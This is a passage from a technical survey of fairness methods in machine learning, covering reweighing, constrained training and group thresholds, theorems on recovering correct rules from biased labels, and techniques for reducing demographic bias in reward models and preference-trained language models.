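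The adjustment did little harm to models that were already nearly fair. In the worst case, the gap grew from 0.9 points to 3.1. The results on a set of consumer loans are more concerning. Before the adjustment, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The adjustment made the rates almost equal by flagging about 40% of borrowers at every income level, though the model had previously flagged fewer than 4% and only 20% actually defaulted. The fairness requirement may not have caused this increase, because the tool also switched to a measure of accuracy that gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight, and Narla did not test that change separately. Someone who looked only at the ratio between income groups would have missed the increase.

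*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared the methods on artificial records generated to protect people's privacy. The generator learns the patterns in real data but adds enough noise to limit what anyone can infer about an individual, and this noise can make models less fair. Reweighing and two ways of adjusting decisions after training were the most reliable remedies. Reweighing often reduced accuracy somewhat, while the adjustments after training usually gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness. Constrained training kept accuracy high but reduced the gaps less. These results support Cruz and Hardt's conclusion and add evidence about reweighing, which they did not test.

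### Building an objective into training

Economists have found a similar pattern outside fairness. A hospital may consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It could train a model with that weighting, or train it normally and apply the weighting to its predictions afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Misaligned by Design*.

They trained neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays and to classify everyday photographs from the CIFAR collections. In most tests they chose one class, such as pneumonia or cats, and gave it 99 times the weight of any other. In "weighted training", errors on that class counted 99 times as much from the start. In "ex post weighting", the network trained without weights, and the researchers then converted its probabilities. With two classes, a predicted probability q of pneumonia becomes

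99q / (99q + 1 − q)

so a 2% chance turns into 67%.

They judged both versions by the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise. Each figure below is an average over five runs, and lower is better.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted training | Ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
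| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 |

Ex post weighting beat weighted training in every case, and in all but lung infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The effect on final classifications was much smaller. On a measure that rewards correct answers according to their weight, the score for pneumonia rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but the average scores for an enlarged heart and lung infiltration did not differ. The conversion was essential, because a network trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than weighted training.

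Autor and colleagues argue that a network has to learn what distinguishes the images as well as choose an answer, and that heavy weights reduce how much this learning lowers the loss. Suppose that a network can only tell that an X-ray has a 10% chance of showing pneumonia. Under the 99-to-1 weights, its best output is already 92%. If it learned enough to raise the chance to 80%, its best output would be 99.7%. The extra knowledge hardly changes the output, so it lowers the loss only slightly and gives gradient descent little signal.

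They describe their result as "spiritually related" to findings in fairness research that favour adjusting predictions after training, but they did not study fairness. The mechanism could apply to reweighing and to the reductions algorithm, which changes how heavily errors are penalised. But fairness weights are usually much milder. In the hiring example, B's positive labels count 2.3 times as much as its negative ones. At that ratio, a 10% chance becomes 21% and an 80% chance becomes 90%, so the model still benefits from learning to tell such cases apart. The effect is probably more serious for a very small group, or one with very few positive labels, where the weights can become extreme.

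Adjusting for the harm of a missed pneumonia requires only the model's prediction, while closing a gap between groups usually also requires knowing each patient's group. A model trained without weights still learns from the hospital's labels. If doctors missed pneumonia more often in one group, ex post weighting would account for the harm of errors but leave that bias in place.

### Choosing where to intervene

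The methods differ most in what an organisation must have in order to use them.

| | Reweighing | Constrained training | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training data | Training data and the training process | Scores, plus labelled cases for setting thresholds |
| Needs each new person's group | No | No | Usually |
| Control over the final gap | Indirect | Direct, but approximate on new people | Direct, but approximate on new people |
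| Extra computing | Very little | Sometimes 10 to 100 times as much | Very little |

Group thresholds are the best default when the labels are reliable, the data is a large table, and the organisation knows people's groups and may lawfully use them. A hospital that buys a risk model from a vendor could set thresholds using its own patients' records, and reset them later without asking the vendor to retrain the model. It should use records the model was not trained on, and check how many patients in each group the new thresholds select.

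Organisations often do not know which group a person belongs to. Defrance and colleagues point out that adjusting thresholds can require sensitive information about a person for every prediction, which is often impractical. A lender that has this information only for a sample of past customers could use it to constrain training. Constraining training is also the better option when the lender must keep the gap between groups below a stated limit, because reweighing offers no direct way to set such a limit.

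Reweighing makes most sense when someone controls the data but not the training, or wants a quick improvement without new software. A public agency that releases records could publish weights with them, though it could not guarantee that every model trained on the records would be fair. The agency would also need a reason to think the difference in labels between groups is an error.

The American employer in the hiring example has fewer options, because the law bars different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. It could reweight its files or train under an equal opportunity constraint, then drop the group column before using the model. Either method leads to the correct rule in this case.

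## When fairness is measured on biased labels

In the hiring example, training under an equal opportunity constraint leads to the correct rule, even though the managers misjudged half of group B's suitable applicants. This is surprising because the constraint uses the managers' labels. It covers only the 125 of B's 250 suitable applicants whom the managers recognised. The files list the other 125 as unsuitable, so a rule can reject all of them without violating the constraint.

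A constraint that uses labels can inherit their bias. Blum and Stangl worked out conditions under which it nevertheless leads to the correct rule.

### A theorem about biased labels

The model allows three distortions in group B's records. Each truly positive case stays in the data with probability β₊, and each truly negative case with probability β₋. A positive case that stays then gets a negative label with probability ν. These omissions and label changes are random, and group A's records are accurate.

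The best rule may differ between the groups, but it must accept the same share of each. It must also be wrong about the same fraction η of people in both groups, whether it accepts them or rejects them. Let r be B's share of the population. Among all rules that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, the one with the fewest recorded errors is the correct rule if two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [ (1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋ ] > 0

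(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [ (1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊ ] > 0

In the hiring example, r is 1/4, η is 0.2 and ν is 1/2. No files are missing, so β₊ and β₋ are both 1. The first expression is 0.40 and the second is 0.65, so the theorem applies.

The proof has three steps:

1. The correct rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels. Random misjudgements remove positive labels from passers and failers in the same proportion. B's positive labels fall from 200 and 50 to 100 and 25, so a rule that accepts the passers still accepts 80% of them.
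2. Swapping people within a group only adds errors. Suppose a rule rejects 25 of B's passers, 10 of whom have positive labels. To keep the true positive rate at 0.8, it has to accept 100 failers, because only 10% of them have positive labels. The first change removes 5 errors and the second adds 80.
3. The remaining alternatives accept fewer people than the correct rule, or more, and equal opportunity then requires a matching change in both groups. Rejecting all of B's passers removes 50 errors, but the rule would have to reject all of A's passers too, which adds 450. The error changes in a straight line between the correct rule and each extreme, so only the extremes need checking. The correct rule contradicts 475 labels, rejecting everyone contradicts 875, and accepting everyone contradicts 1,125.

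The two conditions generalize that last comparison. They hold most easily when B is small, because A's accurate labels then outweigh B's. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people, the theorem covers any amount of random misjudgement or file loss that is not total.

The managers in the example could therefore misjudge 99% of B's suitable applicants. But the theorem assumes unlimited data. With 500 files from B, only two or three positive labels would remain, too few to measure a true positive rate. A large B is also a problem. If B made up 80% of the applicants and the managers misjudged half of its suitable members, the algorithm would satisfy equal opportunity by rejecting everyone in both groups.

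### Which criteria permit the correct rule

The same bias affects other criteria differently. The table shows how the correct rule appears when measured on the employer's files, under several kinds of error in B's records.

| Measured on the files | A | B: half of suitable misjudged | B: half of suitable missing | B: half of suitable passers misjudged | B: half of suitable failers misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
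| Accepted | 50% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% | 20% | 43% | 18% |

When the managers misjudge half of B's suitable applicants, the correct rule violates equalised odds, because the misjudged applicants it passes count as false positives. If those applicants' files had gone missing instead, both of B's error rates would match A's, and the correct rule would satisfy equalised odds.

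Demographic parity fails in the opposite case. Blum and Stangl describe a perfect rule that accepts half of each group. If half of B's positive cases are missing from the data, the same rule accepts only a third of B's remaining records. In the hiring example, the correct rule accepts 40% of B's records and 50% of A's. To close that gap with the fewest recorded errors, the algorithm would accept one in six of the people in B who fail, although it would have found the correct rule without any constraint.

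In the hiring example, demographic parity works when labels are flipped, although Blum and Stangl also call it inadequate for that case. Flipping a label does not change who applied or who passed, so the correct rule still accepts half of each group. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derive exact conditions for demographic parity. With the example's numbers, these conditions come to 0.40 and 0.65, the same as for equal opportunity. Their theorem also seems to imply that demographic parity can succeed when positive cases are missing. That conflicts with the one-third example, unless one measures parity among all applicants and not just the surviving files.

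### Prejudice that isn't random

The theorem depends heavily on every suitable person in B being equally likely to be misjudged. Suppose the managers misjudge half of B's suitable passers but judge its failers correctly. B then has 100 positive labels among its passers and 50 among its failers, so the correct rule's true positive rate in B is 100/150, or 67%, and equal opportunity now excludes the rule.

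The algorithm overcorrects. To raise B's true positive rate to 80% with the fewest errors against the recorded labels, it accepts all of B's passers and a random 40% of its failers. It therefore accepts 70% of B, including 80 unsuitable failers. Measured against true suitability, this rule makes 460 mistakes, compared with 550 for the model trained without a constraint and 400 for the correct rule. The constraint still reduces mistakes, but it no longer produces the correct rule. A tolerance of 13.3 percentage points would fix this, but the files give the employer no reason to choose that number.

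If the managers misjudge only the failers, the constraint harms the group it is meant to protect. This may be the more realistic pattern, since a prejudiced manager can still recognise an excellent candidate. B's passers then have 200 positive labels and 50 negative ones, so an algorithm that only minimises error learns the correct rule and accepts them all. But B's true positive rate appears to be 89%, above A's 80%. Under equal opportunity, the algorithm lowers B's rate to match A's by rejecting 25 of B's 250 passers, 20 of whom are suitable.

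Demographic parity leads to the correct rule in both cases because it ignores the labels. This works only because half of each group passes the test.

### Groups that really differ

Suppose only 150 of B's 500 applicants pass. As before, 80% of passers and 20% of failers are suitable, and the managers misjudge half of B's suitable applicants at random. B now has 120 suitable passers and 70 suitable failers. The correct rule accepts 63% of B's suitable applicants and 80% of A's, so it would violate equal opportunity even if the labels were perfect.

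The constrained algorithm accepts B's passers, as it should, but it also rejects 158 of A's 750 passers at random to bring A's rate down to 63%. It makes about 495 mistakes about true suitability, compared with 490 for the unconstrained model, which rejects everyone in B. The constraint therefore shifts mistakes from B to A without reducing the total.

The objection about infra-marginality also applies when labels are biased. A defender of equal opportunity may still prefer the constrained rule because B no longer bears nearly all the extra mistakes, but that is an argument about how to distribute errors. The claim that a fairness constraint makes decisions more accurate requires the correct rule to be fair in the chosen sense.

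### Extending the theorem

Sharma and Deshpande found a simpler way to see why recovery is possible. If s is a person's true chance of being suitable, random flips and missing files change it, for members of B, to

recorded chance = (1 − ν)s / [ s + (β₋/β₊)(1 − s) ]

A higher s always gives a higher recorded chance, so the bias lowers everyone's score in B without changing their order. In the example, 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.2 becomes 0.1. So some threshold for B always picks out the right people, and a fairness constraint is a way to find it without knowing ν.

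They use this to prove that equal opportunity does not recover the correct rule if either condition fails. They also relax the assumption that the best rule is equally likely to be wrong about everyone. Its chance of a mistake can vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the groups have equal base rates.

Another extension covers any pattern of scores, as long as the classifier can decline to decide. Suppose that passing a case to a human counts as a fifth as bad as a mistake. The best classifier then decides only when a person's score is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. If that classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true labels, training on the biased labels gives the same decisions in every case the best classifier would decide. The theorem does not cover borderline applicants, for whom prejudice probably matters most.

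A further result allows any type of classifier, but its guarantee is much weaker and applies only if small distortions of the data would not change which classifier is best. If B is a fifth of the population, no files are missing and the best classifier stays best under distortions of up to 5%, the theorem covers cases where at most 25% of B's suitable members are misjudged. All of these results assume that errors within B are random.

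### Weights that correct the labels

Jiang and Nachum assume that labellers try to be accurate but are prejudiced. In their model, the true labels satisfy the fairness criterion, and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

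For demographic parity, this assumption has a simple consequence. Within a group, the bias multiplies everyone's odds of a positive label by the same factor. One can undo it by weighting positive and negative examples differently, without changing any labels. The algorithm finds the weights by trial:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate.
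3. If a group's rate is too low, give its positive examples more weight and its negative examples less.
4. Train again, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on biased labels, with the right weight on each example, is equivalent to training on the true labels for a slightly different mix of people.

The managers in the hiring example do not fit the assumption. For passers from B, the true odds of being suitable are 4 to 1, but the recorded odds are 2 to 3, one sixth as high. For failers from B, the true odds are 1 to 4 and the recorded odds are 1 to 9, four ninths as high. If the employer weights B's labels until B's average score equals A's, a positive label in B counts about 3.7 times as much as a negative one. B's passers then score 0.71 instead of 0.8, and its failers score 0.29 instead of 0.2. The decisions are still correct, but a manager who relied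 on the scores themselves would underrate B's passers and overrate its failers.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds are harder to achieve by reweighting, because the formula for the weights depends on the true labels, which are unknown. Jiang and Nachum substitute the recorded labels, so fairness is again measured on biased labels.

Their clearest test used pictures of handwritten digits. They relabelled a random 20% of the training pictures as "2", then measured accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures.

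| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Adjusting the output afterwards | 89.79% |
| Constrained training | 94.05% |
| Label-correction weights | 96.16% |

The weights recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had given the algorithm the true proportion of twos, 10%. To use the same method, an employer would need to know what share of group B is really suitable. On five standard fairness datasets, Jiang and Nachum could test only against the recorded labels. With demographic parity on the COMPAS data, for instance, error rose from 31.49% to 35.44%, and no one can tell how much of that rise came from correcting bad labels.

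### Tests with better labels

Most comparisons of fairness methods measure results on biased labels, which makes fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) cites 2019 simulations by Wick and colleagues showing that fairness and accuracy can rise together when both are measured on unbiased labels.

Simulated data may be simpler than real decisions, so *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) introduced a dataset of real school pupils' records with two sets of labels. One set is the pupils' actual results, and the other, biased set is people's guesses at those results. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) demonstrates such a dataset and describes decision-makers who were biased against men.

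Defrance and colleagues tested fairness methods on these records, which cover 856 pupils. They trained every model on the guesses. When they tested the models on the guesses as well, fairer models were less accurate, as in most of the literature. When they tested on the actual results, fairer models were more accurate. The methods with the best balance of fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the results, so someone choosing a method by the usual test could have picked a bad one. The dataset is small, and school results may have biases of their own, but they are surely a better measure of how pupils did than a stranger's guess.

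Legast and colleagues created more data of this kind by adding bias themselves. They started with student records from three courses in which men and women had similar results, and treated those results as fair. They then subtracted a penalty from the men's marks and reapplied the pass mark. This resembles real prejudice more than random flips do, because a strong student still passes after losing a few marks, while a borderline one fails. They tested eight ways of changing the data or the decisions, at several levels of bias.

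In data from an online science and technology course with 7,040 student records, two methods that looked poor on the biased labels performed best on the original labels. Both reverse a model's least confident decisions, one until acceptance rates match across groups and the other until true positive rates do. Relabelling borderline training examples, deleting the group column, and adjusting decisions to meet equalised odds all looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original labels.

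Deleting the column probably failed because men made up 82% of that course. It would also fail in the hiring example if B were a large enough majority. On other data, deleting the column was often among the best methods.

The researchers also removed records instead of changing marks. Reweighing then worked very well, while relabelling did badly. Relabelling did worst when the records of weaker men were missing, which made men as a group look better than they were. It was set up to raise men's results, so it increased this distortion.

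These tests favour methods that equalise acceptance rates. Legast and colleagues chose courses where men and women passed at nearly the same rate, so equal acceptance rates were already close to correct. They found no conflict between fairness and accuracy under these conditions, but the result would not hold for groups whose true pass rates differ.

### What the records cannot reveal

The employer cannot work out from the files how biased the managers were, which makes it harder to choose between these methods. The files record 40% of B's passers and 10% of its failers as suitable. If the managers misjudged a fraction ν of the suitable ones at random, the true shares are 0.4/(1 − ν) and 0.1/(1 − ν). Any ν from 0 to 60% is consistent with the files.

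| Share of B's suitable applicants misjudged | Passers truly suitable | Failers truly suitable | True false positive rate if B's passers are accepted | Fewest mistakes on B's passers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% | 40% | Reject |
| 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 36% | Either |
| 40% | 67% | 17% | 29% | Accept |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 20% | Accept |
| 60% | 100% | 25% | 0% | Accept |

More files from the same managers would make the estimates of the 40% and the 10% more precise, but would not narrow down ν. An equal opportunity constraint does not help either, because it leads the algorithm to accept B's passers in every row, even the first, where most of them are unsuitable.

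Blum and Stangl point out that one can calculate ν by comparing the groups. Positive labels make up 50% of A's files and 25% of B's, so if the groups are equally suitable, the managers must have misjudged half of B's suitable applicants. But someone who trusts the managers would dispute that assumption.

Two groups can have equal rates of positive labels even when the records are inaccurate, as another of Blum and Stangl's examples shows. Suppose 100 of 400 people in B are truly positive, the same share as in A. The managers wrongly label 50 of them negative and also lose the files of 200 of the 300 people who are truly negative. Of the 200 remaining files, 50 have positive labels, so B's recorded rate is still 25%. Reweighing would change nothing, although half of the truly positive people in the files have the wrong label.

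The employer can still use sensitivity analysis to find how large the bias would have to be to change a decision. In the table, the best decision about B's passers changes when the managers misjudge 20% of B's suitable applicants, so an employer who is confident that the share is higher doesn't need the exact figure. B's false positive rate is much less certain. It could be zero, the same as A's 20%, or twice as high. Legast and colleagues cite a 2020 framework by Fogliato and colleagues for identifying when label bias could make a fairness measurement misleading.

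### Evidence from outside the records

Outside evidence, such as an audit, can narrow the range further. In an audit, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for a protected attribute. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier audit of age discrimination that sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the CVs were comparable across ages, researchers could treat the difference as a measure of discrimination.

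An audit shows how many labels are biased but not which ones. Sariola and colleagues trained a model to estimate how much being younger would have raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and older applicants' rejections to callbacks, starting with the cases where age seemed to matter most, until both groups had the same callback rate. On the full data, this would take about 400 changes in each group.

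They then examined a common remedy, which deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until the callback rates match. They had each model select the top 16% of applicants and compared false positive rates between the age groups. A model trained this way seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points when measured on the original labels, but it favoured younger ones by 4.2 points on the repaired labels. A neural network favoured younger applicants by 9.5 points on the repaired labels.

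Training the first model on repaired labels, in addition to testing it on them, reduced its gap to 1.7 points. Part of that improvement comes from using the same procedure to repair both sets of labels. The reversal between original and repaired labels is more important, though it also depends on which labels the procedure changed. An audit of other companies also cannot show how prejudiced one employer's managers are.

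The employer could instead have other people reassess a sample of its own files. Suppose it samples 50 of the 150 passers in B whom the managers recorded as unsuitable. If the managers misjudged half of B's suitable applicants, about 33 of the 50 should turn out to be suitable. Accepting B's passers is the better rule if at least 9 of the 50 are suitable, so even a small sample could show which rule is better. The new assessors must not share the managers' prejudice, and ideally they would not know each applicant's group.

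Accepting applicants at random avoids relying on anyone's opinion of a CV. The employer could hire 40 of B's passers at random and see how they perform. About 32 should be suitable if the managers misjudged half of B's suitable applicants. If the managers were right, about 16 should be suitable and the other 24 would be bad hires. The employer could leave the failers out of the experiment, because under random misjudgement at most a quarter of them are suitable. A lender could do the same by approving a few of the applicants it would normally reject. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes collecting data through this kind of exploration.

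Random hiring works only if the employer measures performance fairly. If the same managers write the reviews, the new labels may repeat the old bias. A better measure, such as results on a standard work task, would avoid this, much as counting flare-ups of illness did for the hospital algorithm.

Reliable labels of this kind are expensive, so an organisation may have only a few hundred. Ceccon and colleagues suggest using scarce, high-quality data about a disadvantaged group for testing instead of training. Legast and colleagues' data on missing records support this. Models trained without the disadvantaged group often did about as well as those trained on complete data, but only when there was enough good data about the other group and the same patterns held for both.

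## Training language models to treat people equally

A chatbot learns much of its behaviour from people's judgements of its answers. After a model has learned from ordinary text, its developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which one people prefer. These preferences are labels and can be as prejudiced as the managers' verdicts in the hiring example. They are also harder to check, because often no later event shows which answer was better.

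### From preferences to answers

The developer first trains a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to answer y to prompt x. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two answers to the same prompt with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Adding five points to every score under one prompt doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the differences between answers to the same prompt. This means that scores under different prompts can't be compared directly.

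The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy, to give answers that score well:

maximise (average reward) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and stops the policy from losing what it had already learned. For any two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the best policy's odds of giving y₁ rather than y₂ are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

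Suppose a man and a woman each ask how to request a pay rise, and the model can offer either a direct script or cautious advice. Annotators prefer the script 70% of the time when the prompt mentions a man and 30% of the time when it mentions a woman. The reward model learns to score the script 0.85 points above the advice for men and 0.85 points below it for women. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, training with β = 1 reproduces the annotators' rates of 70% and 30%. With β = 0.1, men get the script 99.98% of the time and women 0.02%. Values of β well below 1 are common, so a moderate preference among annotators can lead the model to give men and women different answers almost every time. A threshold amplifies bias in a classifier in much the same way.

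Prejudice among annotators is only one source of the problem. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, also point to surveys that reach some groups less than others and to data that rarely cover uncommon answers. A reward model can also react directly to demographic words. Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that reward models changed their preferences when "I am a woman." preceded otherwise identical answers.

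Image generators have similar problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people in a picture significantly predicted the score that reward models gave it, in a pattern that resembled real-world demographics more than picture quality. Using the scores as a training target changed who appeared in the pictures. The matched pictures often differed in other ways, such as earrings or facial hair, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

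### The same answer under two prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect at Meta. They built 2,582 counterfactual pairs, each with two prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. They labelled 1,737 of the pairs "invariant", meaning that both prompts should get the same help, as with a request for cooking instructions.

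They first tested the reward model alone. For each prompt in the invariant pairs, they sampled 16 answers from a language model and kept the ones with no racial or gendered wording to change. Skywork, an open reward model, then scored each answer twice, once with each prompt in the pair.

| | White rather than black prompt | Male rather than female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in score | 0.243 | 0.236 |
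| Share of comparisons with a higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Increase for answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Increase for answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

These differences are small. If one answer to a prompt scored 0.24 higher than another, it would have a 56% chance of being preferred. The average increase also has no effect under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method that Demir and colleagues used. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below their average, so a bonus that every answer receives cancels out.

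The gap between the last two rows shows that an answer scores about 0.09 points higher for race, or 0.15 for gender, under the prompt it was written for. GRPO can therefore raise the reward by giving the two groups different answers, even when they need the same help.

To test this, the researchers tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 conversations that never referred to a person. The tuned model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on the invariant pairs. Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but also widened the differences between groups.

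### Four ways to train on pairs

The researchers also trained four versions with objectives that link the two prompts in a pair. Let x and x′ be the prompts, and y and y′ the model's answers.

Response Matching adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = GRPO loss + 0.1 × (average over the answer of D(qₜ, qₜ′))

Here qₜ and qₜ′ are the model's probabilities for the next token under x and x′, after the same partial answer. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two distributions are. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

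The other three objectives compare scores instead of wording. Two of them need a rule, τ, that rewrites an answer for the other group. It turns "she can call her doctor" into "he can call his doctor." It doesn't change names, such as "Tamika," or phrases like "Black Friday."

Reward Symmetrization gives each answer the average of its scores under the two prompts:

reward for y = ½ × [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

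In the pay-rise example, the script and the cautious advice now earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model to answer men and women differently. But averaging doesn't penalise inconsistency. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

Reward Expectation Matching tries to equalise the average scores of the two sets of answers, μ and μ′, by reducing

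½ × (μ − μ′)²

In practice, the reward for each answer to x becomes

GRPO reward − α × (μ − μ′) × (the answer's score − μ)

and answers to x′ receive the corresponding correction with the opposite sign. The researchers set α to 0.1. They estimated the averages from the sampled answers, leaving out the answer they were adjusting so that it would not influence its own correction. Suppose answers for men average 6 and answers for women average 5. An answer to a man that scores 8 loses 0.2 of its reward, and an answer to a woman that scores 7 gains 0.2. Part of the method therefore works by levelling down, because it discourages the best answers to whichever group is ahead.

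A larger problem is that μ and μ′ come from different prompts, whose scores have no common scale. If the reward model adds 0.24 to every score under the male prompt, the method finds and corrects a gap even when men and women get identical answers. It can also miss a real difference. In the pay-rise example, a policy that gives every man the script and every woman the cautious advice earns the top score under both prompts. If those top scores are equal, the averages are too, and the method finds no gap.

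Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves both problems by comparing the two sets of answers under the same prompt. It minimises

½ × ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ × ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²

where E means the average over sampled answers. If x is the woman's prompt, the first half compares the answers given to women with the answers given to men, rewritten as if for a woman. Anything the reward model adds to every answer under that prompt cancels out. In the pay-rise example, the men's script scores 0.85 less than the women's cautious advice under the woman's prompt. Under the man's prompt the gap is also 0.85, with the script ahead. Both gaps disappear when men and women receive the same mix of answers.

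Each answer now counts twice, once as written and once after rewriting. If δ is the first gap in the formula and δ′ the second, the reward for an answer to x is

GRPO reward − α × [ δ × (its score − average) − δ′ × (its rewritten score − average) ]

The first average is over the original answers to x, and the second is over the same answers after rewriting. The method still matches only average scores, so two groups could in principle receive different advice that scores equally well.

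### What the training achieved

All five versions scored similarly on held-out prompts that didn't mention anyone's race or gender, so the four new objectives did not reduce helpfulness much. The version trained with ordinary GRPO treated the groups least equally, with the largest gap on DiscrimEval (yes-or-no scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues) and the lowest accuracy on questions where equal treatment was correct.

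Three language models also scored free-text answers on four criteria: whether the advice would change with the person's group, whether the answer assumed the person was less able, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it made unrequested comments about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the highest overall score, and its remaining faults were mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers.

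Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice tests but much worse in free text. Asked about the role of a "male change management executive", the model described a general management job. For a female executive, it made gender inclusion a central part of the job and claimed that women have stronger empathy. The judges gave this pair 27 out of 100, although the divergence between next-token probabilities was only 0.007. The penalty compares these probabilities for the two prompts after the same partial answer. Once that answer mentions gender, the model will probably continue on that subject under either prompt, so the penalty stays small even when the answers it actually generates are very different.

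The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, did not detect the problem. On its ambiguous questions, every trained version showed less bias than the starting model, including the one trained with ordinary GRPO. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that training had made the model fairer.

All four objectives slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. Reward Expectation Matching ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above the starting model's. Even after training with the transformed version, answers written for a group scored between 0.41 and 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than rewritten answers from the other group. Before training, the equivalent averages were 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender among answers with no racial or gendered wording. Doubling α to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap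 further but lowered the reward and the judges' scores.

The judges' scores are noisy. All three judges gave the same rating 81% of the time on invariant pairs, but most ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.26 (where 1 is perfect). Each judge also saw one answer at a time and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other person. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but a judge could still miss a difference that would be obvious with both answers side by side. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the amount of bias could be quite different with other models.

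### Constraining the reward model

Demir and colleagues left the reward model as it was and changed how the policy learned from it. Choi and colleagues change the reward model itself, with a method called FARO. For each recorded preference, let p be the probability the reward model gives to the answer people actually chose. FARO fits the preferences as usual, but limits how much the average p can differ between groups:

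| average p in group 1 − average p in group i | ≤ γᵢ, for every other group i

Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity. Their "equalised odds" applies the limit separately to pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly. Their "counterfactual fairness" applies it within each level of a permitted attribute, such as age. Comparing every group only with group 1 keeps the number of limits manageable. For example, three genders and three employment statuses make nine groups, which need eight comparisons instead of 36. But if each group may differ from group 1 by 2 percentage points, two other groups may differ from each other by 4. FARO enforces the limits with the proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues.

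These criteria differ from the ones with the same names in classification. Demographic parity ignores the labels in classification, but here it requires the reward model to agree equally well with the labels in each group. This is useful when the groups consist of annotators, because it stops the model from learning a minority's preferences less accurately than the majority's. The researchers trained on PRISM, which suits this purpose because it groups human preferences by people's social and demographic attributes.

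It does not help when the preferences are prejudiced. In the pay-rise example, the reward model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.7 in 70% of the men's cases and 0.3 in the other 30%, an average of 0.58. The average for women is also 0.58, because their preferences are the same with the two answers swapped. The reward model therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly, and it also satisfies the other two criteria if preferences don't vary with the permitted attribute. Yet a language model trained on its scores gives nearly every man the script and nearly every woman the cautious advice.

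FARO comes with a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model exceeds the limits by no more than roughly

ρ + R/√T + √(log(1/δ)/n)

where constants multiply the last two terms. ρ is the error left in each round of training, R is the cap on the Lagrange multipliers, T is the number of rounds and n is the size of the smallest group. More computing shrinks the first two terms, but only more data from the smallest group shrinks the third. The proof also assumes a convex problem, which training a neural network is not.

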